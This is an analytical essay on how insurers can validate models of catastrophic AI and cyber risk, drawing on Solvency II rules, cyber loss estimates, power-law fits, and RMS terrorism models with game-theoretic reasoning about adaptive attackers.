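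The hardest thing to test is how likely failures are to occur together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. An insurer could validate all ten parameters separately and still underestimate a catastrophe, because a catastrophe happens when many things go wrong at once. For hurricanes, geography provides much of the information about which losses will occur together, because a storm that strikes Florida damages neighbouring buildings there but none in California. Insurers have no comparable way to tell how far the damage from a flaw in an AI model would spread.

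### What European rules require

Insurers in the European Union can calculate their required capital with their own model, called an internal model, if their supervisor approves it. Article 124 of Solvency II, in EIOPA's *Validation standards*, requires them to test such a model regularly against experience. They must compare the predicted probability distribution with past losses and with "all material new data and information". They must also check the quality of their data and measure how much changes in key assumptions alter the results. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Validation Standards* contained similar requirements for British insurers in the February 2024 version of its rulebook.

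The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires two further checks. Insurers must run the model more than once on the same data to see whether the results are stable. The estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss can shift between runs because simulations use random draws and only about 50 in 10,000 simulated years have a loss above that level. Insurers must also do a reverse stress test, in which they start from their own failure and work back to the most probable events that could cause it.

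These provisions do not exempt risks that have no loss record. Article 121 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), on statistical quality standards, requires "adequate, applicable and relevant actuarial and statistical techniques", which leaves room for judgement. Article 122 lets an insurer calibrate its model with a time period or risk measure other than the one-year 99.5% standard, which corresponds to a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer could choose a 1-in-10-year loss, which it could check much sooner, but it would then have to extrapolate to the 1-in-200-year loss, because it must still give policyholders equivalent protection.

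An insurer has no past losses against which to test a model of AI catastrophe, so the other checks matter more. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, where the 1-in-200-year loss depended heavily on the chance of a common failure, the insurer would learn from a sensitivity test that its capital figure was unreliable, but not which figure to use. A reverse stress test is more useful. The insurer could discover that the failure of one foundation model would bankrupt it, and reduce its exposure to that model, without estimating the probability of the failure. It would still have to judge which of several ruinous events was the most likely, but ranking events is easier than estimating the probability of each.

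### How little quiet years show

A few years without a catastrophe don't rule out a high rate of catastrophes. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of λ a year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is ln 20/*T*, or about 3/*T*.

After ten years without a catastrophe, the bound is 0.3 a year, so the insurer can rule out only rates higher than about one catastrophe every three years. Ruling out a 1-in-100-year rate takes 300 such years, and a 1-in-200-year rate takes 600. Even the Atlantic hurricane record, which begins in 1851, is short by this standard. If a type of hurricane has never appeared in it, the record alone cannot rule out that type occurring about once every 58 years. This is why hurricane modellers need physics and damage data.

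Quiet years also provide little evidence for choosing between models. Suppose one model puts the catastrophe rate at 1 in 200 years and another at 1 in 20. A quiet decade has a 95% chance under the first and a 61% chance under the second, so it favours the first by only 1.6 to 1. An underwriter who began by thinking the two models equally likely would now give the first a 61% chance of being right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 67 quiet years, and distinguishing a 0.4% annual chance from a 0.6% one at the same odds would take about 1,500.

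A catastrophe is much stronger evidence than a year without one. If one catastrophe happened during that decade, the evidence would favour the 1-in-20 model by 6.4 to 1, but the insurer would get that evidence only by incurring the loss.

Engineers can collect evidence faster when many similar machines run separately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an example from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. About 1,200 reactor-years without an accident would have favoured the report's estimate by 20 to 1, and a fleet of 100 reactors accumulates that many in 12 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. The same method fails for a foundation model with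 1,000 customers, because they all depend on the same system and a year without an accident therefore counts as only one year of evidence.

Forecasts of ordinary years can also create false confidence in a model's tail. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) includes a forecast, made in the second quarter of 2018, of how many personal records hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of that year. The median forecast was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual number was close to the median. This was a real outcome test because the forecast was made before the result was known, but it tested only the middle of the distribution. A model with the same median and a 5% chance of more than 70 billion would have done just as well. Even if the original 5% estimate is right, a half-year with more than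 7 billion stolen records should occur only about once a decade.

### Decisions that need no exact probability

A risk model that fails a test against outcomes, or cannot be tested that way, may still be good enough for some decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give different estimates of annual damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. An insurer can use this kind of shared result. For instance, spreading customers evenly across four foundation models cuts the loss from any one foundation model's failure by about three-quarters, whether the annual chance of failure is 0.1% or 5%.

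Capital is a harder case, because the insurer needs an upper estimate of its losses. Jackson and colleagues report that many AI risk models may give only a lower estimate, since each covers a few scenarios out of a very large number. A more detailed model may not help. If nobody has evidence for the extra parameters, it can look more precise while depending on more guesses.

### What the cyber estimates agree on

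Cyber insurance is the nearest test case for AI because cyber losses also spread through shared technology. Insurers have sold cyber cover since the late 1990s, yet estimates of the worst plausible loss still differ widely. Trout, who works at AIUC but did not receive its funding for this research, collected seven of these estimates.

| Year | What the estimate measures | Where | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
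| 2014 | Insured loss, probable maximum of unstated frequency | World | £20bn |
| 2015 | Economic loss over five years, chosen scenarios | US | $1,024bn |
| 2018 | Economic loss, 1 in 100 years | Financial firms worldwide | $270bn–$350bn |
| 2019 | Insured loss, chosen scenarios | US | $23.8bn |
| 2022 | Insured loss, chosen scenarios | UK | £29bn |
| 2023 | Economic loss over five years, chosen scenarios | US | $1,100bn |
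| 2023 | Insured loss, 1 in 250 years | US | $30bn |

The largest figure is about 46 times the smallest. Trout argues that differences in definition explain much of this gap, and that comparable estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten. Economic losses include uninsured losses, and some of the figures add up five years of slower growth. The four estimates of insured loss support the argument, since they range only from about $24 billion to about $36 billion.

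The estimates agree less than they seem to. The British estimate is about one and a half times the 2019 American one, but the British economy is around a seventh of the size, so the estimated loss is roughly ten times as large relative to the economy. Most of the estimates also describe a chosen scenario without a probability, so they can help an insurer set policy limits but cannot be used to build an exceedance curve. No catastrophe of this size has happened, so even full agreement would not show that the estimates are right.

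Trout also cites loss ratios (claims divided by premiums). In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the loss ratio for cyber insurance was 32.4%, lower than in previous years. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums. Trout concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, although he adds that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes contributed to their profits.

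An insurer's loss ratio tests how well it priced ordinary claims, but a good ratio is weak evidence that it priced rare catastrophes correctly, because an insurer that undercharges for them also looks profitable until one happens. The 2017 figure also omits some NotPetya losses. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, so a low loss ratio in cyber insurance did not mean that insurers as a whole had priced the attack correctly. Losses then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which few people foresaw, and treats it as a failure to price pandemics. But insurers have to pay for losses with unforeseen causes too, so excluding those years makes the test easier to pass.

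### Extrapolating from small events

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to learn about large cyber events from small ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes. They used Google's Gemini model to separate isolated losses from those that shared a cause in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They identified more than 150 events, each with at least two victims, from over 5,000 claims. Four of the events were known catastrophes, including the CrowdStrike update and the attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The researchers checked 600 of the labelled claims by hand and found four mistakes.

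They measured an event by the number of organisations that claimed, weighted to allow for years with fewer claims in the dataset. They did not use claim payments, because deductibles and limits hide part of each loss. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events by this measure, which suggests that the number of victims is a reasonable guide to cost.

The researchers then tested whether event sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of an event of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). The best fit was α = 1.74. The probability of an event larger than *x* is then proportional to *x*^(−(α − 1)), or *x*^(−0.74), so events above a given size are about 5.5 times as common as events above ten times that size. (The paper prints the exponent as −1.74 here, but its answer matches −0.74.) In a standard test, 52% of datasets simulated from the fitted power law matched it less well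 than the real data did, above the 10% minimum the researchers had set for calling a power law plausible.

From this fit, Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event the size of MOVEit happens every 4 years on average, one ten times as large every 28 years, and one 100 times as large every 206 years. They put the loss from MOVEit at $2 billion, so the largest of these events would cost $200 billion. They consider that large but manageable for insurers, and note that five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion.

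The 206-year figure is very uncertain. When the researchers refitted the model to 10,000 resampled versions of their data, the standard deviation of the result was 621 years. Averaging return periods also makes a catastrophe look rarer than it is. If one fit gives a return period of 50 years and another gives 950, the average is 500 years, but the average annual chance, which an insurer's expected claims depend on, is about 1 in 95.

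Extrapolating this far also assumes that the power law continues beyond the data. A lognormal distribution, in which very large events are much rarer, fitted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. Five years of claims cannot show which curve is right at 100 times the largest event, and an insurer would set very different prices depending on which one it used.

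The number of victims can also be a poor guide to cost. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and cost an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.58 billion), according to Uddagiri in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. That is more than Henderson and colleagues' value for MOVEit, but the attack started at a single company and might add very little to a count of insured claimants.

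The best available outcome test uses a dataset of 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years, which does not depend on the claims used to fit the model. Henderson and colleagues count nine events in 28 years that were at least ten times the size of MOVEit, where the model predicts one. If the true rate were one in 28 years, the chance of nine would be about one in a million. They respond that 82% of the losses in the dataset fell between 1998 and 2004, and that with a slightly higher value for the starting event, only one event since 2005 is ten times as large. This is a fair defence if the internet has changed since then, but in that case data from 2024 may also soon stop applying.

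A fitted exponent this low creates another problem for pricing. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, explain that when the chance of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than 1/*x*, the distribution has no finite average. They found this pattern in most types of cyber loss, based on 3,792 usable losses from a database of 132,126 events. Henderson and colleagues' power law, with an exponent of 0.74, also has no finite average. An insurer using it must decide how large a loss can get before it can calculate an expected loss, the starting point for a premium. Each tenfold increase in that maximum raises the expected loss by at least 80%.

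In practice, losses have a maximum. Wheatley and colleagues found a significant upper cut-off in the size of data breaches, since a thief cannot take more records than the largest database holds. Policy limits also cap what an insurer pays. Henderson and colleagues add that people react during an attack. For example, companies that NotPetya had not yet reached switched off their computers. These limits make the infinite average less alarming, but the premium still depends on where the insurer sets the maximum, and the claims data contain little evidence about where it should be.

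### Will AI cover mature as cyber did?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that silent policies already cover much of this liability, and that affirmative AI cover will start small and grow as cyber cover did. They also recommend treating different kinds of AI liability separately, so that a difficulty with one need not delay cover for the others. They describe cyber insurance as a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone, which is hard to reconcile with a Munich Re survey, cited by Uddagiri, that put worldwide premiums at close to $15 billion in 2025. On either figure, cyber insurance became a large market despite early doubts about whether insurers could price it.

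The main objection is that AI changes faster than claims data arrive. Claims can take years to settle, and researchers then need time to collect them. The power-law study, published in September 2026, used data ending in 2024, before an AI agent carried out the ransomware attack that Sysdig described. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models are snapshots, while attack and defence methods change from month to month. The experts at their workshop feared that the people who build and update such models lack the resources to keep up.

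Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence about the current risk if the risk has been growing. Suppose AI use doubles every year and the rate of catastrophes doubles with it. Ten years without a catastrophe then provide only as much evidence about the current rate as two years at the current level of use, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to almost 2. The 95% upper bound on the current rate would be 1.5 catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing. Old data could also make the risk look too high if safeguards have improved, and attackers' choices can change the rate even when the technology stays the same.

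Modellers can also use data other than claims. Uddagiri, a product manager at Moody's, says the company revised its cyber model because attackers now develop exploits for new software flaws more quickly, probably with help from AI tools. Security researchers can measure that speed within months, long before the resulting claims settle. Moody's sells the model and has a reason to present it as current, but the example shows that a modeller can update part of a model without waiting for losses. Nobody has shown that such updates make predictions of the largest losses more accurate.

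Critics also dispute how well cyber insurers have done. According to Trout, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff use the cyber record to argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI developers. Trout accepts the difficulty but expects rough measures, such as a company's size and sector, to keep total claims in line with premiums. That is plausible for frequent claims, because an insurer that charges too little soon finds out and can raise its prices the next year. It doesn't work for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the insurer before it can adjust.

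The cyber precedent is therefore good evidence for Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that insurers will sell much more AI cover, especially for frequent losses and with modest limits. It gives little reason to expect that time will validate models of the largest losses. Even if insurers had seen no cyber catastrophe since the late 1990s, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still be about one every nine years. The cyber market grew without its models of the largest losses being validated against outcomes, partly because insurers used limits and exclusions to avoid paying for those losses.

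## How adaptive attackers upset calibration

Claims data on attacks record what attackers chose to do under the defences of the time. An insurer that calibrates a model by matching its probabilities to past frequencies in those data assumes that attackers would make the same choices again. That assumption fails against an adaptive attacker, who, unlike a storm, changes target, method or timing when defences change.

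### An attacker with two targets

Suppose an attacker can make one attempt, against either target A or target B. For simplicity, the victim loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Expected gain | Chance after A improves its security | Expected gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.3 | 24 |

At first the attacker always does better by attacking A, so every recorded attack is on A. Then A improves its security. A model that treats the choice of target as fixed predicts that the expected loss per attempt will fall from 50 to 10. But the attacker now does better by attacking B, so the expected loss falls only to 24, a drop of 52% instead of the predicted 80%.

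The error matters most to B's insurer, which has seen no claims and has probably charged very little. It now faces an expected loss of 24 per attempt, although nothing about B has changed. More data from before the change would not have helped, because every attack in it would have been on A.

Once A's success chance falls below 0.24, further spending on A achieves nothing, because the attacker has already left. Bringing the loss per attempt down to 10 would require cutting B's success chance to 0.125. This can mislead insurers that give discounts for security measures. If only a few customers have a measure, attackers avoid them, and their claims look very low. Once every customer has it, attackers have no easier targets, and the measure may save much less than the early data suggested.

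### What cheaper attacks do

Attacks also cost money and time. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a simple economic model in which attackers proceed only if they expect to profit. If an attempt in the example costs 30, neither target is worth attacking after A improves its security, and the losses stop. If AI tools then cut the cost to 20, B becomes worth attacking and the expected loss returns to 24, even though no customer has become less careful.

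Cheaper attacks can also bring in new attackers. Suppose there are many firms like B and like the improved A, one skilled attacker with a cost of 20 per attempt, and ten less skilled attackers with a cost of 40. Each attacker can make one attempt a year. Only the skilled attacker finds an attempt worthwhile, and the expected annual loss is 24. If AI cuts everyone's costs by a third, the less skilled attackers still face a cost of about 27, so none of them attacks and the expected loss stays at 24. If AI halves everyone's costs, all eleven attack and the expected loss is 264. An insurer watching its claims would see no change when costs had fallen by a third, then an elevenfold jump by the time they had halved.

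Cheaper attacks also make new targets profitable. Suppose a small firm is worth 30 to an attacker and an attack has a 0.5 chance of success, so the expected gain is 15. Nobody attacks the firm when an attack costs 20, but attacking it becomes profitable when the cost falls to 10. An attacker with time for only one attempt would still prefer B, while one whose AI tools can run many attempts at once would attack both B and the small firm.

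*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes how language models can change both sides of this calculation, by making it cheaper to find flaws in little-used software and by raising the profit from each victim, for example through blackmail tailored to that person. According to the paper, ordinary people will need precautions that once only officials, the wealthy and dissidents needed. Its assessment in May 2025 was that the attacks it studied were probably still too expensive to be profitable. That assessment is now old, and criminals have since used AI tools to break into hundreds of FortiGate devices, although with a simpler kind of attack.

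An opinion article, Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), argues that cyber risk stayed manageable partly because few people had the skill for serious attacks. If so, insurers' claims records reflect the scarcity of skilled attackers as well as the weakness of customers' defences, and AI may be ending that scarcity. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first, so the attack rate need not rise, but insurers cannot assume it will stay the same.

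### The terrorism model that Woo built

Terrorism insurers faced this problem two decades ago. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and nobody had modelled the concentration of insured value in Manhattan, according to *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023). A year later, the catastrophe-modelling company RMS launched a terrorism model based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's (*RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model*, Insurance Journal, 2002). Major (2002) also proposed using game theory in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, and warned that modellers would need access to terrorism experts.

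Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the RMS model, explained its reasoning in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*. The model starts with utility, meaning how attractive a target is to the terrorists. Experts sort cities into tiers (*C*) and types of target, such as bridges and skyscrapers, into classes (*T*). Woo then assumes that utility falls by a constant proportion with each step down the ranking:

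log *U* = *k*₀ − *k*₁*C* − *k*₂*T*

Terrorists who always struck the most attractive target would be easy to stop, so Woo assumes that they randomise. They choose probabilities such that the defender gains the same benefit from extra protection wherever it goes. The probability of an attack on a target is then inversely proportional to its utility multiplied by the improvement that extra protection would bring. Attractive targets already have heavy protection, so Woo assumes that this improvement shrinks as utility rises, in proportion to *U*^(−λ). The probability of an attack is then proportional to *U*^(λ − 1), which gives:

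log *P* = *a* − *b*₁*C* − *b*₂*T*

Only *b*₁ and *b*₂ determine the relative probabilities. If *b*₁ halves the probability with each tier, a bridge in a third-tier city is a quarter as likely to be a target as one in a first-tier city. Woo compares the formula with the one seismologists use for the frequency of large and small earthquakes and says modellers can estimate its two numbers from data, with expert judgement where data are sparse.

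The result depends heavily on λ, which nobody can observe directly. Values between 1 and 2 make the most attractive targets the most likely to be attacked, but by less than their utility alone would suggest. That matches Woo's claim that game theory shifts attacks away from the best-defended targets. However, Woo requires only that λ be above zero, and with values below 1 the same formula would make the least attractive targets the most likely to be attacked.

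Target substitution is Woo's term for terrorists switching to another target when the original one becomes harder to attack. RMS wrote in slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) that terrorists tend to attack the less secure of two equally attractive targets. Woo's published formula accounts for this only on average. It has no term for security at a particular building, so it gives two similar buildings in the same city the same probability even if only one has improved its security.

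Security also changes over time. In Woo's simplest illustration, a successful major attack makes governments tighten security, and no further major attack succeeds until they relax it. If strict security lasts an average of four years, and the next successful attack comes an average of two years after governments relax it, then one attack succeeds every six years on average. If strict security lasts eight years instead, one succeeds every ten. So unlike a quiet period between storms, a quiet period just after an attack may mean only that security is still strict, and the danger can grow as the quiet continues.

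The model also allows for multiplicity, or several coordinated attacks at once, which Woo (2004) calls a signature of Al Qaeda in *Managing the Risk of Terrorism*. If a company insures properties in two distant cities, one earthquake is unlikely to hit both, but one terrorist group could choose to attack both on the same day.

Interdiction is when the authorities stop a plot before the attack. RMS added a new method for it in 2010, based on the size of the terrorist cell and the complexity of its plan, according to Insurance Journal (2010). Woo (2013), in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling*, gave Congress the resulting estimates for cells of one to ten people, including these:

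| People in the plot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the authorities stop it | 26% | 46% | 60% | 78% | 95% |

All ten of Woo's figures fit the formula 1 − 0.74^*n* to within about a percentage point. The formula gives each extra member an independent 26% chance of exposing the plot, so the whole table depends on that one estimate. Independence is doubtful for a cell such as the two brothers who bombed the Boston marathon, and Woo notes that a family offers fewer chances for information to leak.

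Under these estimates, very large losses are less likely because ambitious plots usually need more people. AI could weaken that protection. If AI tools let one person do the work of ten, the chance of escaping interdiction would rise from 5% to 74% on RMS's figures. Those figures describe terrorists under Western surveillance and do not transfer directly to cybercrime, but attackers with fewer accomplices have fewer people who might give them away.

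### How RMS revised the model

RMS updated its terrorism model regularly. In one revision, it expected Al Qaeda to adapt by making smaller attacks on more accessible commercial targets (PropertyCasualty360's *Evolving Terror Threats Added To RMS Risk Model*). In October 2004, RMS rated the threat to the United States higher than a year earlier (Claims Journal's *RMS Updates U.S. Terrorism Risk Model*, 2004). Eleven months later, it rated an attack on US soil slightly less likely but an extreme attack more likely (Claims Journal's *RMS Model Reports Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses*, 2005). The 2007 version lowered the estimated average annual loss by 3% and added new types of attack (Canadian Underwriter's *RMS predicts smaller 2007 terrorist attacks but bigger payload*).

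In July 2012, RMS cut its estimate of planned major attacks in the United States from four a year to three. Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014) says this was the only change, and it lowered both the frequency of attacks and the average annual loss by 19%. Average loss moves in direct proportion to frequency, so the model's detail on targets and blast damage did not affect the percentage drop. RMS had set the new frequency using a panel of experts and ten years of data on arrests and plots.

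By 2014, RMS put the worldwide frequency of major attacks 85% below its 2006 level, according to Carrier Management (2014). RMS still considered smaller attacks likely (*Managing the changing landscape of terrorism risk*, 2014). RMS said a later version of its model left the overall frequency unchanged in six countries, including the United States and Britain, but made bombings less likely and armed attacks more likely in response to recent plots. Its competitor AIR Worldwide (2011) had also lowered the frequency and severity of attacks in its model, on the advice of a panel that included former FBI and CIA officials.

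Revising a loss model often makes sense when attackers adapt, but it also makes the model harder to test. A modeller who changes the probabilities after each new pattern of attacks can always offer a model that fits past attacks. Insurers therefore need to know how well each version predicted the attacks that came after it.

### What the London bombings and the plots could test

In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, Woo (2005) called terrorism risk assessment a young discipline compared with seismology and meteorology. He told Congress in 2013 that the models had reached a level of "validation and maturity" that should inform the debate over terrorism insurance. His evidence includes the attack by four suicide bombers on London's public transport on July 7, 2005.

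In a later essay for RMS, Woo presents that attack as an opportunity to validate the model. The bombers chose a transport system with little security over a guarded government building, and Britain over the United States, whose border controls they would have struggled to pass. These choices fit target substitution, but they fit almost as well with the simpler explanation that British terrorists attacked a crowded place in their own country. The attack is therefore little reason to prefer Woo's model.

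The bombings provided even less evidence about the frequency of attacks. Tom Larsen of EQECAT, another modelling company, thought it "inconclusive" whether the risk had changed, since the attack was one of the outcomes modellers already considered possible (PropertyCasualty360's *Risk modeler London attack not surprising* (2005)). The bombings also could not test the RMS model's loss estimates, at least in the version that Mitchell and Silke describe. The London bombers carried their bombs themselves, and that version includes only bombs so large that terrorists would probably need a vehicle to deliver them. It excludes smaller bombs because they are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses.

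Target substitution has some broader support. RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011) reports that governments strengthened their own buildings after 2001 and that attacks on hotels more than doubled over the following decade. RMS had predicted a move towards commercial targets, which counts in its favour. But terrorist violence also rose substantially worldwide over that decade, according to the same report. Hotel attacks could have doubled because terrorists attacked more targets of every kind, and only a rise in the hotels' share of attacks would show substitution.

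Successful attacks in the West were rare, so RMS also used foiled plots. ProgramBusiness reported 33 known plots against the United States from September 2001 to the end of 2009, and PropertyCasualty360 (2012) counted about 30 attempted major plots in a decade that had led to convictions. Foiled plots are better evidence of what terrorists want to attack than a handful of successes, but the record omits plots that nobody discovered and attacks that security deterred before anyone began planning. It can also reflect police methods. Of the five plots against major commercial buildings that Woo listed for Congress, two were FBI sting operations, and their targets may be poor evidence of what the suspects could have attacked alone.

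The data also include too few of the largest plots to test estimates of how often they are stopped. Even if the authorities had stopped ten out of ten plots with ten members each, the chance of such a plot getting through could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, about five times the RMS estimate.

Woo (2015), in *Paris in the Winter*, counted four successful major plots in North America and Western Europe since 2001, in Madrid, London, Boston and Paris. He concluded that terrorism's frequency was less volatile than that of natural hazards. If such attacks happen independently at a constant rate, four in about 13 years are consistent with an average of anything from one every 12 years to four every five years. That range is too wide to support his conclusion, although his argument that counter-terrorism limits repeat attacks gives a separate reason to expect low volatility.

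The definition of a major attack changed too. Woo's first paper on the model defined it as one causing more than $1 billion of loss or 500 deaths. RMS's 2011 retrospective counted any attack at least as severe as a car bomb, and found more than 2,400 worldwide in a decade. Madrid, the deadliest of Woo's four, killed nearly 200 people, well below the original threshold of 500 deaths. An insurer worried about a repeat of September 11 learns little from a count that includes much smaller attacks. Woo (2019) wrote that human decisions make the uncertainty in terrorism losses highly volatile, and that modellers must consider what might have happened as well as what did.

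Mitchell (whose contact address is at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter) and Silke found hardly any academic work on whether commercial terrorism models are accurate. They compared the three main models and found that their projected losses differed significantly, although all three used a similar basic method that had hardly changed since their release.

More than 100 insurers, reinsurers and brokers were nevertheless using the RMS model by 2006, according to RMS (2006). They used it partly to find where their policies were concentrated and to calculate the loss from an attack they had chosen. Neither use requires an estimate of how often attacks happen. Woo told Congress that there was no upper limit to what terrorists might destroy, and wanted a government backstop for the most extreme losses.

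### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents, to help the government decide where to spend its biodefence money. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram of successive steps with a probability for each branch. Specialists supplied the probabilities for the steps that terrorists would decide.

In 2008, a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the assessment at the department's request criticised it for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee said this was appropriate for natural disasters but not for people who observe defences and look for weaknesses, and that the probability of a terrorist choosing a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also argued that a first attack would change every assumption in the model, so the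 department could not use the same probabilities for later attacks. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

The two-target problem also arises in public spending. If the government stockpiles a treatment for one agent and leaves the old probabilities in the model, the model will count attacks as prevented even though terrorists might carry them out with a different agent.

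The National Research Council committee offered three alternatives. The first models a terrorist who chooses the best available option. The second has three stages, in which the government invests in defences, the terrorist sees them and attacks, and the government responds with what it has. The third is a game between the two sides in which the consequences depend partly on chance. The committee also discussed red-team exercises, in which people play the attackers and try to win.

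DHS (2008) rejected much of this after seeing a draft. It said its specialists had considered terrorists' goals and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, so the assessment already reflected an intelligent adversary. It also said a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75–80% of the ranking. The department accepted only one of the mathematical errors that the committee alleged, and said that error had not affected the results.

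DHS also asked the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to poll experts and review the research. It sent their findings to the president of the National Academies in May 2008, attached to the DHS response (2008). According to the department's summary, they found that using expert probabilities for terrorists' decisions was reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. This counts against the claim that the method was simply wrong, though DHS had commissioned the work to help answer its critics and conceded that it was not a full and formal discussion. The critics had interests too, since the committee's chair, according to DHS, had spent a year presenting one of the recommended alternatives at conferences.

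DHS's best argument was that two of the committee's alternatives assumed too much about what terrorists know. In both, the terrorist chose the attack that would do the most damage, although even the government's own experts could not always predict which attack that was. A realistic model would require data on what terrorists believe their attacks would do, and DHS said no such data existed.

Expert probabilities can work while defences stay the same, because a specialist can estimate how terrorists will respond to current security. Those estimates fail once the defences change. Specialists would have to give new probabilities for every combination of defences, which the committee called a daunting task. Similarly, an insurer can reasonably ask experts how likely an attack is this year, but it cannot use their answer to calculate how much a new security requirement would save.

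### Whether game models solve the problem

A game model can calculate the attacker's choice only after someone supplies the attacker's payoffs. In the two-target example, the prediction that the attacker would move to B assumed that B was worth 80 to them. They would still move if B were worth 40, because a 30% chance of 40 is worth 12, and attacking A is now worth only 10. If B were worth 30, they would stay with A. If the attacker's chance of success at A had fallen only to 25%, attacking A would be worth 25 and attacking B 24, so a 5% error in either target's assumed value could reverse the prediction.

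Attackers' payoffs may also have little to do with insured losses. Woo's measure of utility includes a target's symbolic value and how well people in the Middle East know its name. Experts have to estimate both, so the model still relies on the expert judgement that the committee criticised, but at an earlier stage.

One response is adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender puts a probability distribution on what the attacker wants instead of assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs and probabilities. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies it to monitoring extremist websites and describes its analysis as a preliminary, theoretical step. If an insurer thinks that B could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the attacker, with every value equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that the attacker moves to B. If B's owner would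 still lose 80, the expected loss per attempt is about 19. This estimate reflects the insurer's uncertainty about the attacker better than 10 or 24 does, but it still depends on a distribution that the insurer has guessed.

Insurers can get a firmer result by calculating an upper limit on the expected loss per attempt. Whatever the attacker wants, that loss cannot exceed 24, because neither target has a higher expected loss. To calculate the limit, the insurer must know all the targets and how likely an attack on each is to succeed. The limit does not indicate how many attempts there will be.

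Game models improve on fixed-target models because they allow for attackers responding to changes in defences. But they cannot provide a reliable estimate of how often attackers will strike when nobody has observed those attackers' motives and resources. Ordinary cybercriminals are easier to model than terrorists because ransom demands and payments leave a record of their payoffs.

### Does insurance attract ransomware?

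Insurance can change those payoffs. If a company can pass a ransom on to its insurer, criminals may expect it to pay more. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021), a game-theoretic study, observes that insurance relieves victims of the cost but leaves attackers' incentives in place, because they still get paid. Ransomware groups also change their software when security researchers release free tools that unlock victims' files.

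The best evidence concerns the size of ransom demands. Tom Meurs, a Dutch police officer, studied 453 ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2021 for his doctorate and found that attackers search a victim's files for an insurance policy soon after breaking in (TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*). If they found one, their demands were often 2.8 times as high, and as much as 5.5 times as high if they had also stolen important data, according to NewPush's *Cyber insurance triggers higher ransom demands* (2025). Insured companies paid 44% of the time, an average of $800,000, while uninsured companies paid 24% of the time, an average of about $150,000.

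On those figures, an attack on an insured company brings in an average of $352,000, nearly ten times the $36,000 from an uninsured one. Insurance may not cause all of that difference, because larger companies are more likely to buy cover and can also afford larger ransoms.

It is less clear that criminals choose victims because they are insured. A member of the ransomware group REvil told a journalist that the group targeted insured companies, according to Morphisec's *Cyber insurance may be making ransomware worse*, but a criminal has reasons to exaggerate and Morphisec sells security software. In a survey for the security company Barracuda, 77% of insured organisations had suffered at least one successful attack, compared with 65% of uninsured ones (CSO). Companies that expect attacks, or have already had one, are more likely to buy insurance, so the gap could exist even if attackers ignored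 insurance.

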